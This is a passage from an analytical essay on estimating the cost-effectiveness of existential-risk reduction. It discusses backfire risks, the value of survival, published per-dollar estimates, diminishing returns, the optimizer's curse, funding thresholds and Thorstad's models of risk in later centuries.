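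Rethink Priorities says that, for certain kinds of work, any project that might reduce the risk might also raise it, and it gives AI projects a "nontrivial" chance of raising it. The exact numbers are less well supported. The team had planned to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't reach a consensus, and now advises users to put very little trust in them. A commenter warned that many users will keep the defaults anyway, and the team agreed that this was a fair criticism. Users who keep the defaults also accept the assumption that a project's effect is positive overall.

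Another commenter found it odd that the tool gave the large AI project a higher chance of failure than a small one. One would expect more money to raise both the chance of success and the chance of a backfire. The team agreed. In another reply, it said that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", so it would be plausible for the large project to have a higher chance of some effect but a lower chance of a good one.

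Suppose that change doubles the probability of an effect to 5.4% and lowers the chance that the effect is good to 50%. The expected benefit rises by about 15%, because the default backfires are so mild, and a modeller who looked only at that figure would prefer the revised settings. But the break-even ratio falls from 2.33 to 1. If backfires were 1.2 times as large as successes, the project would still do good on average under the original settings but would do harm under the revised ones.

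### How projects can raise the risk

A well-known example concerns asteroids, the subject of Matheny's early model. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a system able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Many more asteroids pass close to Earth than hit it, so someone who wanted an impact would not have to wait for a natural one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the natural risk of an extinction-level asteroid impact is one in a million per century. A perfect deflection system would remove that risk, but it would still do net harm if it created a chance of more than one in a million per century that somebody would use it to cause such an impact. Misuse seems unlikely because changing an orbit takes years, other countries could see it happening and push the asteroid back, and a government bent on destruction has quicker weapons. But few people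 can judge the behaviour of governments precisely enough to say that the chance is below one in a million per century.

Work on biological risks has a similar problem, because scientists often have to handle dangerous pathogens to defend against them. In 2011, researchers in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn which mutations health authorities should watch for, but critics feared an accident, or that somebody would copy the method. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable case involves spending $250 billion on health systems around the world, which would presumably pay for many more laboratories. Their formula counts the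 risk that this spending removes but leaves out any risk that it adds.

In AI, the usual worry is that safety work speeds up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made chatbots better behaved, but also much more useful and easier to sell. Whether this raised or lowered the overall risk depends on how much it sped up development and what people would have used instead, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

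Research can have side effects even when it doesn't build anything. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, discuss how studying existential risk could backfire by increasing other catastrophic risks. They also argue that the field's dominant approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. If they are right, the people with the most money to spend on the problem may prefer solutions that don't restrict their own activities, which would be a reason to lower q.

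These examples are much stronger evidence for a q below 1 than for a b above 1. The anthrax letters were a real backfire, but they killed five people, which is far short of extinction. Large backfires and large successes both remain hypothetical, so we can't determine the ratio between them from the historical record.

### Can funders screen out the backfires?

Funders don't choose projects at random. If q is 0.55, the funder barely knows whether the project will raise or lower the risk, and a careful funder would turn it down or first pay for research on the doubtful part. Funders can also stop a project that starts to go wrong. On this view, the average backfire among all conceivable projects matters little, because the worst ones will never get funding or will lose it early.

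The break-even calculation shows how much this could help. In the version of scenario 1 where one backfire in ten is large, if the funder catches half of all backfires before they do any damage, the expected reduction rises from −0.025 to about 0.10 basis points per $1 billion, two-thirds of the original figure. But if the funder catches half of the ordinary backfires and none of the large ones, the expected reduction is almost zero, at 0.008.

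Large backfires are probably harder to catch. Nobody can withdraw a laboratory method once other scientists have read it, and a deflection system that is safe under the government that builds it may be unsafe under a different government fifty years later. Funders also get very little feedback. A charity that hands out bed nets can count malaria cases and change its methods, but nobody will ever observe the risk of extinction falling by 0.002 percentage points. Funders therefore have to screen projects by judging arguments, which often come from people who want the grant.

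The reply works best for inherently safe projects. Telescope surveys find asteroids without moving them, and better ventilation and masks protect people from any airborne pathogen without revealing how to make one. For such work, a q of 0.9 or higher seems reasonable, and it is then hard to reverse the sign of the result by changing b.

### Is survival good?

Even a project that can't backfire does harm if V, the value lost in a catastrophe, is negative. The units used in most of the models rule this out. On the QALY scale, zero means being dead and one means a year in full health. Muñoz Morán's average of 0.85 QALYs per person therefore measures health and leaves out much else that could make a future bad, including what people do to other beings.

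In the simulation tool, future people are exactly as well off as people today, which the team thinks is probably pessimistic. Rethink Priorities found that the value of individual lives makes little difference to the results compared with how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. This is true of the size of the result, but not of its sign. If future lives are twice as good as ours, V doubles. If they are on average slightly worse than nothing, V is negative, and rapid expansion through space makes it enormously negative.

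The break-even point for survival has the same form as the one for backfires. Suppose survival leads to either a good future or a bad one. V is positive as long as the badness of the bad future, divided by the goodness of the good one, is less than the odds of getting the good one. With a 90% chance of a good future, the odds are 9 to 1, so V is negative only if the bad future is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. With a 99% chance, the threshold rises to 99 times.

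Farmed animals are the most concrete reason to doubt that survival is good. If a year of human happiness counts as 1, Duffy's reader estimates that a year of the animals' suffering counts as −4.64, which would make a year of survival under present conditions worth 1 − 4.64 = −3.64. The suffering would have to fall to about a fifth of its present level for survival to have zero net value. But a limited period of farming matters little in a long future. If farming ended after 150 years and the human population stayed constant, about 550 more years at today's level of happiness would make up for it. A donor who accepts the estimate could therefore think survival is bad over Duffy's 150 years but very good over a million years.

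A bad state that never ends is much more serious. If humanity had a one-in-a-million chance each century of falling permanently into such a state, for instance under a cruel regime that nobody can remove, it would spend on average about 0.5% of the next million years there. Survival would then be a net loss only if the state were more than about 200 times as bad as ordinary life is good. If the chance were one in 10,000 per century, humanity would spend about 37% of the time there, and the threshold would fall to about 1.7 times. The same arithmetic applies to permanent changes for the better, which would raise V. A longer future makes both kinds of change more likely, so the sign of V depends increasingly on which kind can happen more easily.

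Optimists point out that people try to make their own lives better, while hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. A richer and better informed society should be more able to get what it wants, so on average its power should do good. Survival also keeps options open, because people can reform a bad future but can't reverse extinction.

But farm animals suffer as a side effect of people wanting cheap meat, and they have no say in it. The same could happen to conscious digital minds, if such minds are possible, and in far greater numbers. The argument from options has a similar weakness, because the people with the power to reform a bad future may be the ones who made it bad. So the optimists' case is weaker for beings who can't look after their own interests, and they may far outnumber those who can.

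Some disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what the future will look like. Some philosophers believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so for them almost any large future has a negative V. People who hold this view usually work to prevent the worst futures rather than wish for extinction, which would also kill everyone alive.

Cremer and Kemp make the broader objection that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large amounts of value, and that this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. Someone who rejects those assumptions can still want humanity to survive, but has no reason to accept the V in the models as a measure of how bad extinction would be.

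### What would come after humanity?

V is the value of a future with humanity minus the value of a future without it. The models generally set the second value at zero. Several commenters on the Rethink Priorities tool questioned this.

One commenter guessed that only 1% of human extinctions would be existential catastrophes, meaning they would permanently destroy most of the future's potential. The commenter expected that if humanity died out in the next few centuries, it would most likely be because AI systems or other descendants had replaced it with humans' approval. Intelligent life might also evolve again. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 5.5 million years ago, and Earth should remain habitable for another billion years. If the wait for a similar species follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5.5 million years, the chance that none appears in those billion years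 is e^(−1,000/5.5), or about one in 10^79.

Nobody should take that last figure literally, and the commenter said that the true chance is higher because the model may be wrong. A large comet, for example, could kill the apes as well and set evolution back much further. Another commenter put the chance that intelligent life does not evolve again on Earth at 20%, then halved it to allow for aliens, leaving a 10% chance that nobody would be around to use the resources humanity left behind. (This commenter later thought re-evolution somewhat more likely.)

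If humanity's successors did as well as humanity would have done, these guesses would cut the long-run part of V by a factor of 100 or 10. That correction is large, but small compared with the range of estimates for the size of the future, and it doesn't reduce the loss to people alive today. V could turn negative only if the successors did better than humanity would have. A strictly impartial utilitarian has no obvious reason to rule this out, since another species might turn the same resources into more happiness. The second commenter moderately preferred human control, because other beings would be less likely to share human values. For someone with that preference, V is positive partly because they care whose values shape the future.

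### A mediocre future

The future could also be good, but far less good than it might have been. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this is the likely outcome if humanity survives. They divide the value of the future into two factors, the chance that humanity survives and how well things go if it does, and think there is much more room to improve the second.

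Their reason is that a near-ideal future requires getting many things right at once, such as how to treat digital minds or use the resources of space, and one serious moral error could lose most of the value. If five such things matter independently and humanity achieves half of what is possible on each, the result is 0.5^5, or about 3% of the best possible future. The essays also consider the reply that people will come to agree on the right values, or that groups with different values will strike bargains that give each most of what it wants. They treat bargaining as more promising than agreement, but argue that neither makes a near-ideal future likely by default.

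A mediocre future still has a positive V, so this argument doesn't change the sign, nor does it lower most of the estimates discussed so far. Duffy and Muñoz Morán start from lives about as good as today's, which is mediocre by the standards of *Better Futures*. The argument has a larger effect on estimates that reach astronomical values by assuming that nearly everything will go right.

Donors can also fund work to make the future better if humanity survives. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of what is possible. The expected loss from extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the value of the best possible future, while the expected loss from falling short after survival is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. A donor who accepts these numbers could still prefer to fund work on survival, but only if a dollar spent on it removes more than 36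 times as large a share of the corresponding loss as a dollar spent on making the future better.

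## How much risk can a given sum of money remove?

To compare spending on survival with spending on a better future or on bed nets, a donor needs to estimate how much a dollar reduces existential risk. In the general formula, this depends on p, the chance that a project changes the risk at all, and d, the size of the reduction if the project works. These two inputs have the least evidence behind them. Nobody has measured how much a grant changed the chance of human extinction, so every published figure is a guess, though some are more careful than others.

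### The chance of any effect

Duffy assumes that her $100 million projects have either a 20% or a 90% chance of changing existential risk, values she calls "pretty high". In Rethink Priorities' simulation tool, the large AI project has by default only a 2.7% chance of any effect, although it costs at least $8 billion.

The result is proportional to p, so cutting p from 0.9 to 0.2 divides the result by 4.5, and cutting it to 0.027 divides it by 33. Either cut can make a good project less cost-effective than bed nets, which yield 19.1 life-years per $1,000, but neither can make it harmful. The table applies the lower values to five of Duffy's scenarios, with results in life-years per $1,000.

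| Scenario | Duffy's p | Duffy's result | Result if p is 0.2 | Result if p is 0.027 | Value of p that ties with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 13 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 88 | 20 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 188 | 42 | 5.6 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 844 | 188 | 25 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 806 | 806 | 109 | 0.005 |

Scenario 4 is about ten times as cost-effective as nets with Duffy's p, but less than a third as cost-effective as nets with the tool's p. Scenario 9 still beats nets under almost any assumptions, because success there removes so much risk.

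The results for a p of 0.027 are a harsh test, though, rather than a forecast. If p is literally the chance of "any effect", it should be close to 1, because a project that employs a few hundred people for several years will almost certainly change the chance of extinction by some minute amount. For the formula to work, p has to be the chance of an effect about as large as d, and that chance should fall as d rises. Duffy doesn't link the two. Her scenarios 4 and 11 have the same p, although a success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion in scenario 4 and 500 to 1,000 in scenario 11. The tool's 2.7% is for a project that costs about a hundred times as much as Duffy's and would presumably remove far more risk if it worked.

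One user thought that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. A developer at Rethink Priorities replied that money may not solve much. If the technical problems of making AI safe are too hard, no budget will be enough, and if they are easy, somebody will solve them without the donor's help. Money makes a difference only if the difficulty lies in between, and even then companies and governments have to adopt the solution. This reasoning fits problems that need a complete solution better than it fits protective equipment, where twice the money buys about twice as many masks.

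It also can't explain the tool's odd default, which made the large AI project more likely to fail than the small one. Anyone with $8 billion could run the small project and not spend the rest, so the large project can have a lower chance of success only if the extra money does harm. A large project may well achieve less per dollar, but a modeller should express that through its cost and the size of its effect.

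### Published guesses on one scale

Many of the published figures go back to a question Linchuan Zhang posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) asked how much it would be rational to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). Zhang defined existential risk to include any catastrophe that would permanently destroy more than half of the future's value.

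Zhang was comfortable with $100 million, leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity wouldn't last, and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. Zhang reached these numbers by working backwards from a single project that people had recently come round to funding, but declined to name it. Oliver Habryka offered a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion. He thought existing projects were more cost-effective than that but saw little hope of scaling them up.

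William Kiely also worked backwards, starting from someone else's expectation that the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as a global health fund. Counting only the lives of people alive at the time of extinction, he got $34 million to $340 million per basis point, but added that this was the wrong way to find the answer.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given a much higher estimate in an interview: $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Her estimate was deliberately cautious and was for research into faster responses to new pathogens. She thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

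Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities made an "extremely rough" estimate for a pilot project that would show how to scale up food production in a nuclear winter. She put the cost at $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The Centre for Effective Altruism's model of 10,000 researchers is even more optimistic, but its modeller told Lewis that the effect size was "just pulled from the air".

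| Estimate | As stated | Basis points per $1 billion | Basis for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, best case | $250 billion removes 1% of a 2% risk | 0.008 | assumption |
| Lewis | $1 billion a year for a century lowers a 1% risk to 0.99% | 0.01 | adapted from Millett and Snyder-Beattie |
| Cotra | $200 trillion per world saved | 0.05 | cautious bar for pandemic research |
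| Habryka | $1 billion per basis point | 1 | gut feeling |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion per basis point | 1–10 | one unnamed project |
| Lifland, AI | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | 3.3 | supposition |
| Buhl | $260 million per basis point | 4 | rough model of one project |
| Kiely | $34 million to $340 million per basis point | 3–29 | comparison of two funds |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | £5 billion removes one percentage point | about 14 | "pulled from the air" |

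The highest figure is more than 3,000 times the lowest. Over Duffy's period, spending on risk reduction breaks even with bed nets if $1 billion removes 0.16 basis points of risk, which falls between Cotra's figure and Habryka's. If only the next few generations count, bed nets are the better use of money according to the first three rows, and risk reduction is better according to the other six.

Four of the nine rows fall within the range of 0.1 to 10 that Clatterbuck reports from surveyed researchers, and Kiely's partly overlaps it. Duffy, who also collected earlier estimates, treats 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion as outside what researchers in the field suggest. This partial agreement is weak evidence, because the guesses often build on one another. Lifland assumes that $25 billion removes 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes, then uses the same number for nuclear war because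 he knows of no estimate for it. In *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, Vasco Grilo (2022) uses 2.17 basis points per $1 billion as the standard that a project should meet. That number is the median of six figures, five of them from answers to Zhang's question. Zhang warned in 2022 that basing large decisions on such off-the-cuff numbers would produce "information cascades", in which people copy one another and mistake the result for agreement.

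Newer figures don't help much. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) gives several, but Sempere wrote it some years before publishing it. He also cites the simulation tool as estimating that it costs $1.6 million to $4 million to remove a basis point of risk, which looks like a mistake. The figure comes from a user's remark to Rethink Priorities that the large AI project lowers existential risk by about 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means 60 basis points, each one costs $133 million to $333 million, so $1 billion removes 3 to 7.5 basis points.

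The 0.6% is more likely to be a relative reduction than an absolute one, because the tool defines its projects by the proportion of risk they remove. If the average reduction were 0.6 percentage points, then with a 2.7% chance of any effect and the default chance of a backfire, a success would have to remove about 36 percentage points of risk. That is more than twice the total existential risk for this century that Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice*, about one in six. On a starting risk of 10%, a relative reduction of 0.6% would be 6 basis points, or 0.3 to 0.75 basis points per $1 billion.

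### From a large budget to the next dollar

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would remove a certain amount of risk. A donor with $1 million has to scale that amount down, usually by dividing it by 250,000, which assumes that the risk removed is proportional to the money spent.

Scaling up a small project's results in a straight line can badly overstate how much risk a larger sum would remove. Zhang gives the example of a $100,000 project that would prevent 10% of the risk from asteroids, which Ord puts at one in a million this century. This equals 10 basis points per $1 billion, which is as good as anything Zhang would hope to fund. But the whole asteroid risk is only a hundredth of a basis point. At a constant rate, the first $1 million would remove all of it, and the other $999 million would remove no more asteroid risk.

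Grilo's estimate for a climate fund has the same problem on a larger scale. He multiplies the risk reduction per tonne of greenhouse gas by the number of tonnes that the fund prevents per dollar, and gets a mean of 0.64 basis points per $1 billion. The calculation assumes that a dollar prevents an average of 2,340 tonnes. At that rate, about $1.6 billion would prevent all 3.76 trillion tonnes that he expects the world to emit between 2020 and 2100. Grilo thinks the number is too high. It comes from guesses that range from a tenth of a tonne to 10,000 tonnes per dollar, and the highest guesses pull up the average. His median result is about a hundredth of the mean.

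Grilo also quotes estimates by David Denkenberger, whose own organisation works on foods that people could produce after a catastrophe blocks the sunlight. The top of one range for such foods, which covers roughly the first $100 million, is equivalent to 80,000 basis points per $1 billion. That is 800 percentage points, more than any risk can fall, and Grilo warns against applying the estimate to a full billion.

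The obvious correction is to assume diminishing returns, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, proposed a simple way to model them in 2014. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion to solve, and all four seem about equally likely. Each tenfold increase in spending is then as likely as any other to solve the problem, and the same is true of each doubling. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of total spending, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

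If each doubling of cumulative spending removes 100 basis points of risk, a field that has spent $1 billion removes 100 basis points with its next billion. A field that has spent $10 billion removes about 14, and one that has spent $100 billion removes 1.4. The effect of an extra $1 billion therefore varies by a factor of 70, even though the problem and the people working on it are the same.

For a single $100 million project in a field that has already spent $10 billion, Duffy's assumption of constant returns causes little error, since the project raises total spending by only 1%. It causes larger errors when a donor applies a figure from a small, young field to a large budget, or the other way round. The logarithmic model also fits poorly for projects that achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size, such as a vaccine factory, because the last dollar needed is worth more than the first.

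How much risk a dollar removes also depends on when it is spent. A reader asked Zhang whether someone planning to earn money and donate it later should expect less risk reduction per dollar, given the billions that other donors had already set aside. Zhang agreed that the estimates applied only to money spent at the time.

Zhang's and Cotra's figures may differ partly because they describe different dollars. Commenting on Grilo's analysis, Denkenberger suggested that Open Philanthropy's figure described the last dollar it would ever spend, while the others described the next one. He added that the lower, last-dollar standard is the right one for urgent opportunities. A funder that will eventually pay for every project above that standard loses one it would have funded whenever such a project disappears before the money arrives.

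### What other people would have done

A donor's effect is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same project, the donor's effect is whatever that funder does with the money it saved, which could be almost as valuable as the project or nearly worthless.

Funders who know this can end up waiting for each other. Sempere describes two funders who both like project A best but disagree about the second-best. If the first holds back, the second pays for A, and the first can fund its own second choice. This works unless both funders try it. Funders can also turn a project down because others have, assuming that the others know something they don't.

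Estimates can also count the same success several times. If a law that reduces the risk needed a researcher, a campaigner and a supportive minister, each of their funders can truthfully say that the law would not have passed without them. Adding up their claims would count one law three times. Sempere mentions Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit among everyone who contributed. He thinks nobody could calculate them for existential risk, because that would require knowing what happens under every combination of contributors. Instead, he advises reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a success depends on.

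Alexandrie and Eden avoid the question of tractability in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* by assuming that governments care only about the short run and have already spread their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of lives. If one risk were cheaper to reduce, governments would have spent more on it until the advantage disappeared. A small donor who cares about the long run can then ignore p and d, and need only compare each risk's long-run losses with its short-run losses.

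Real governments don't equalise returns across risks, although assuming that they do is an elegant way around missing data. American spending on asteroid detection, for instance, was once a tiny fraction of what the usual valuations of a life would have justified for asteroid defence. If budgets are that far from equal returns, some risks remain much cheaper to reduce than others, and the donor still has to estimate p and d.

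### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Suppose that ten projects would each remove one basis point of risk per $1 billion, but the donor doesn't know this. An evaluator estimates the effect of each project and is typically off by a factor of about three in either direction, so some estimates are near 0.3 basis points and others near 3. The highest of the ten will typically be about 6, so a donor who gives $1 billion to that project expects to remove six basis points but removes one. With a hundred projects to choose from, the highest estimate will be about 18 times the true value.

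James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The bias comes from choosing the project with the highest estimate, which usually ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. This happens even though the evaluator in the example doesn't lean towards high or low estimates.

The curse is worse where the errors are larger. If estimates for existential risk are typically off by a factor of ten, the highest estimate among ten equally good projects will be about 35 times the true value. Duffy's scenario 7 is 44 times as cost-effective as bed nets. Duffy didn't select this hypothetical scenario from a set of applications, but a donor looking for a real project like it will have to choose among applications. The evidence on bed nets is good enough to keep the errors small, so comparing estimates for the two causes favours existential risk,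 which people know less about.

Zhang reasoned that anyone who singles out a project as promising probably views it more favourably than other people do, and made some allowance for this, but the allowance was also a guess.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a more systematic correction in 2011. He recommended treating a cost-effectiveness estimate as a rough measurement and combining it with a *prior*, which is what one would have expected of such a project before seeing the estimate. The rougher the measurement, the closer the final answer should stay to the prior.

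Suppose a donor expects a typical project to remove 0.1 basis points of risk per $1 billion, give or take a factor of ten. An evaluator claims that one project would remove 10, also give or take a factor of ten. The two estimates are equally uncertain, so they deserve equal weight, and the donor's central estimate for the project should be 1, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. If the evaluator could be wrong by a factor of 100, the central estimate drops to 0.25. So a donor should often prefer a modest claim with good evidence to a spectacular one with poor evidence, even if nothing suggests bias.

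How much this matters depends on the shape of the prior. If the donor's uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 1 with a spread of 1, a claim of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 raises the estimate only to about 1.001, so the donor can almost ignore the claim. A prior that allows for a few exceptional projects leads to a much smaller correction. In the example with equal weights, the central estimate falls from 10 to 1, but the average, which risk-neutral donors use, is still about 3.8 because there is a small chance that the project is extraordinarily good.

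Defenders of large estimates can point out that some health programmes are many times better than typical ones, which counts against the bell curve. They can also object that there is no record of past successes from which to build a prior for existential risk, so Karnofsky's method corrects one guess with another. Both points are fair, but neither justifies taking the estimate at face value. That would mean assuming in advance that a project that removes 100 basis points is as likely as one that removes a hundredth of a basis point, and hardly anyone believes that. If all existential risk estimates are equally rough, the correction will change those projects' lead over bed nets but not which of them ranks first.

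### Setting a threshold

Funders have to decide on applications even though they can't measure how much risk a project would remove. SoGive, a British charity evaluator, commissioned Sempere's piece to help it find the most it should pay per basis point of risk removed. Sempere reviews ten ways of judging projects.

He rules out randomised trials, because nobody can run several copies of the world and see which ones survive. Natural experiments are unlikely but possible, since a fellowship could compare the people it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. He recommends estimating intermediate results, such as research papers or contacts with policymakers, and simply checking whether an organisation is doing anything at all or is absurdly expensive. Scoring projects with a checklist is feasible, but he advises against it because a project with twice the score isn't twice as good.

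Using another funder as a benchmark is not much better. Sempere considered the Long-Term Future Fund but decided against it, partly because its evaluators spend only about an hour on each grant and partly because its results vary so much from year to year.

He thinks much of the confusion about prices comes from mixing up what a thing is worth with what one should pay for it. He estimates that good headphones are worth at least $6,000 to him in health and productivity, but he can buy excellent ones for under $500. One participant in Zhang's discussion valued a basis point of risk reduction at $3.5 billion, because it would save 700,000 expected lives and charities can save a life for about $5,000. That is a sensible limit for someone choosing between existential risk and global health. Someone who has already decided to work on existential risk should pay as little as possible, and no more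 than the best alternative project costs.

Sempere calculates three thresholds:

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | How he reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with enthusiasm | $4.2 million | about 240 | all the money available to the field, divided by the whole risk |
| Fund | $27 million | about 37 | total effect of AI safety researchers, divided by their cost |
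| Never fund above this price | $3.2 billion | about 0.3 | cost of the largest project humanity could organise |

None of the guesses from Lewis to Kiely meets the first threshold, which describes what the field would need rather than what money can do. Sempere assumes that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk is 7% to 30%, then asks how much each basis point of reduction would have to cost for the money to remove all of that risk.

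The second threshold is closer to an estimate. Sempere guesses that AI safety researchers have together lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, that there are between 300 and 10,000 of them, and that each has cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. SoGive's editors disagreed with all four inputs. The calculation counts only the good the researchers have done. It also gives an average for the whole community, including its earliest members, whereas a donor needs to know the effect of adding one more researcher. Sempere replies that a selective training programme probably does at least as well as the average.

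His results also depend heavily on the kind of average. The median cost is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because in some of the random draws the researchers achieve almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. Averaging the risk reduction per dollar instead gives 136 basis points per $1 billion, or about $7 million per basis point. As with Lewis's cost per life-year, this last method is the right one for a risk-neutral donor, and it also gives the lowest cost.

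Sempere sets his loosest threshold by imagining a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and lowers the risk of extinction from 100% to zero. If a smaller project costs more per basis point than this one, he takes that as a sign of gross inefficiency. He admits the logic isn't conclusive, since a small group might care more about the future than humanity as a whole does.

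A commenter on *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* (2023), SoGive's first attempt at setting a threshold, asked why a funder needs one at all, when it could fund the most cost-effective project first and work down the list until the money runs out. That works if every project is already on the list. A funder that expects better applications next year needs a standard for deciding when to save its money, although, as the commenter noted, it is hard to set one before seeing a good number of applications.

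The choice of threshold can change whether a project looks worth funding on a cautious estimate. Duffy's scenario 2 removes 0.3 basis points of risk per $1 billion, or one basis point for about $3.3 billion, so it narrowly fails the test that Sempere designed to reject only hopeless projects. Yet over her 150-year horizon it yields 47 life-years per $1,000, more than twice as many as bed nets. A donor choosing between causes should fund it ahead of nets, but a donor who funds only existential risk work and believes Sempere's figures for AI safety research should turn it down.

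## How does the value of a reduction depend on risk in later centuries?

Removing a basis point of extinction risk this century does much less good if something else kills everyone in the next. In the general formula, the benefit of a success is d × V, and V depends on the dangers that remain after the project ends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom left those later dangers out of a well-known 2013 calculation. He imagined one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives if each person lives for 100 years. Lowering the risk of losing those lives by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, saves 100 million lives on average. Bostrom called his assumptions conservative because they exclude space settlement and digital minds.

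### One chance in a hundred million

The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad argues that it makes an enormous change look tiny. Bostrom's 10^−8 is a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out within the billion years. If the period risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, r can be at most about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad reports 1.6 in a million, but his own formula gives 1.84.) Many people who work on existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century, about 100,000 times as high.

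Nobody alive today can make such a change alone, because most of the ten million centuries are beyond their influence. Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. If one generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per century. Each generation suffers only a small part of the harm from extinction, and none can punish its descendants for carelessness.

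A donor could still lower this century's risk by 10^−8, but Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for that reduction is right only if nothing else ends humanity during the following billion years. The dispute is therefore about what will happen in later centuries. One reader's post, *There's a typo in the title of this post*, objects to Thorstad's title for this reason, arguing that his three "mistakes in the moral mathematics" are really modelling assumptions about risk and population over time. That seems fair, though an assumption can badly distort an estimate without being a mistake in arithmetic.

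### If the risk never changes

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed the simplest model that includes later risks, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended it. Every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v × (1 − r) / r

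At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect afterwards. The absolute reduction is f × r. If humanity survives this century, it gains the century itself, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v × (1 − r) / r. Together these come to v / r, so the project is worth

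f × r × (v / r) = **f × v**

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on r. When r is higher, the reduction lowers the chance of extinction by more, but the expected future it saves is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating it entirely would be worth only one more century. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion life-years, so removing a trillionth of the risk is worth one life-year.

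If a project subtracts a fixed amount Δ from the risk, its value is **Δ × v / r**, so it is worth less when the risk is higher. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a tenth as much as reducing it from 2% to 1%. In Bostrom's example v is one billion lives per century, so his cut of 10^−8 saves 50 lives if the risk is 20% per century and 1,000 lives if it is 1%. The cut would save 10 million lives, a tenth of his figure, only if the risk in every century were about one in a million.

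Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, concludes that publicising high estimates of existential risk may weaken the case for reducing it. Whether he is right depends on how the cost of reducing risk varies with the level of risk. If a given sum removes the same number of basis points at any level of risk, he is right. If it removes the same fraction of the risk, a high estimate makes no difference. A high estimate strengthens the case only if money removes a larger fraction when risk is higher, perhaps because people have neglected the obvious precautions.

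If existential risk is 20% in each later century, caring about the distant future makes little difference to a donor's decision. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 0.8 trillion life-years, and surviving this century is worth 4 trillion life-years. That is only 3.4 times the 1.18 trillion at stake in Duffy's 150 years, and it lowers the break-even with bed nets from 0.16 to about 0.05 basis points per $1 billion.

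Making the benefit last longer helps less than one might expect. A project that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth f / (1 − f) × v / r. With r at 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth about half the value of one century. A permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 times the value of one century, but no known project comes close to a cut that large.

Reducing risk is worth more if the future keeps getting better, and the increase is far larger when risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries when r is 20%, and about 50,000 when r is 0.2%. Under cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, it is worth 60 present centuries when r is 20%, and 75 million when r is 0.2%.

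### The biosecurity model with other dangers added

The same reasoning drastically changes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates. Their formula counts another million years of human survival as a benefit whenever a biosecurity project prevents an extinction, although other dangers could end that future early. The project does not change the risk from these other dangers, which is called the *background risk*.

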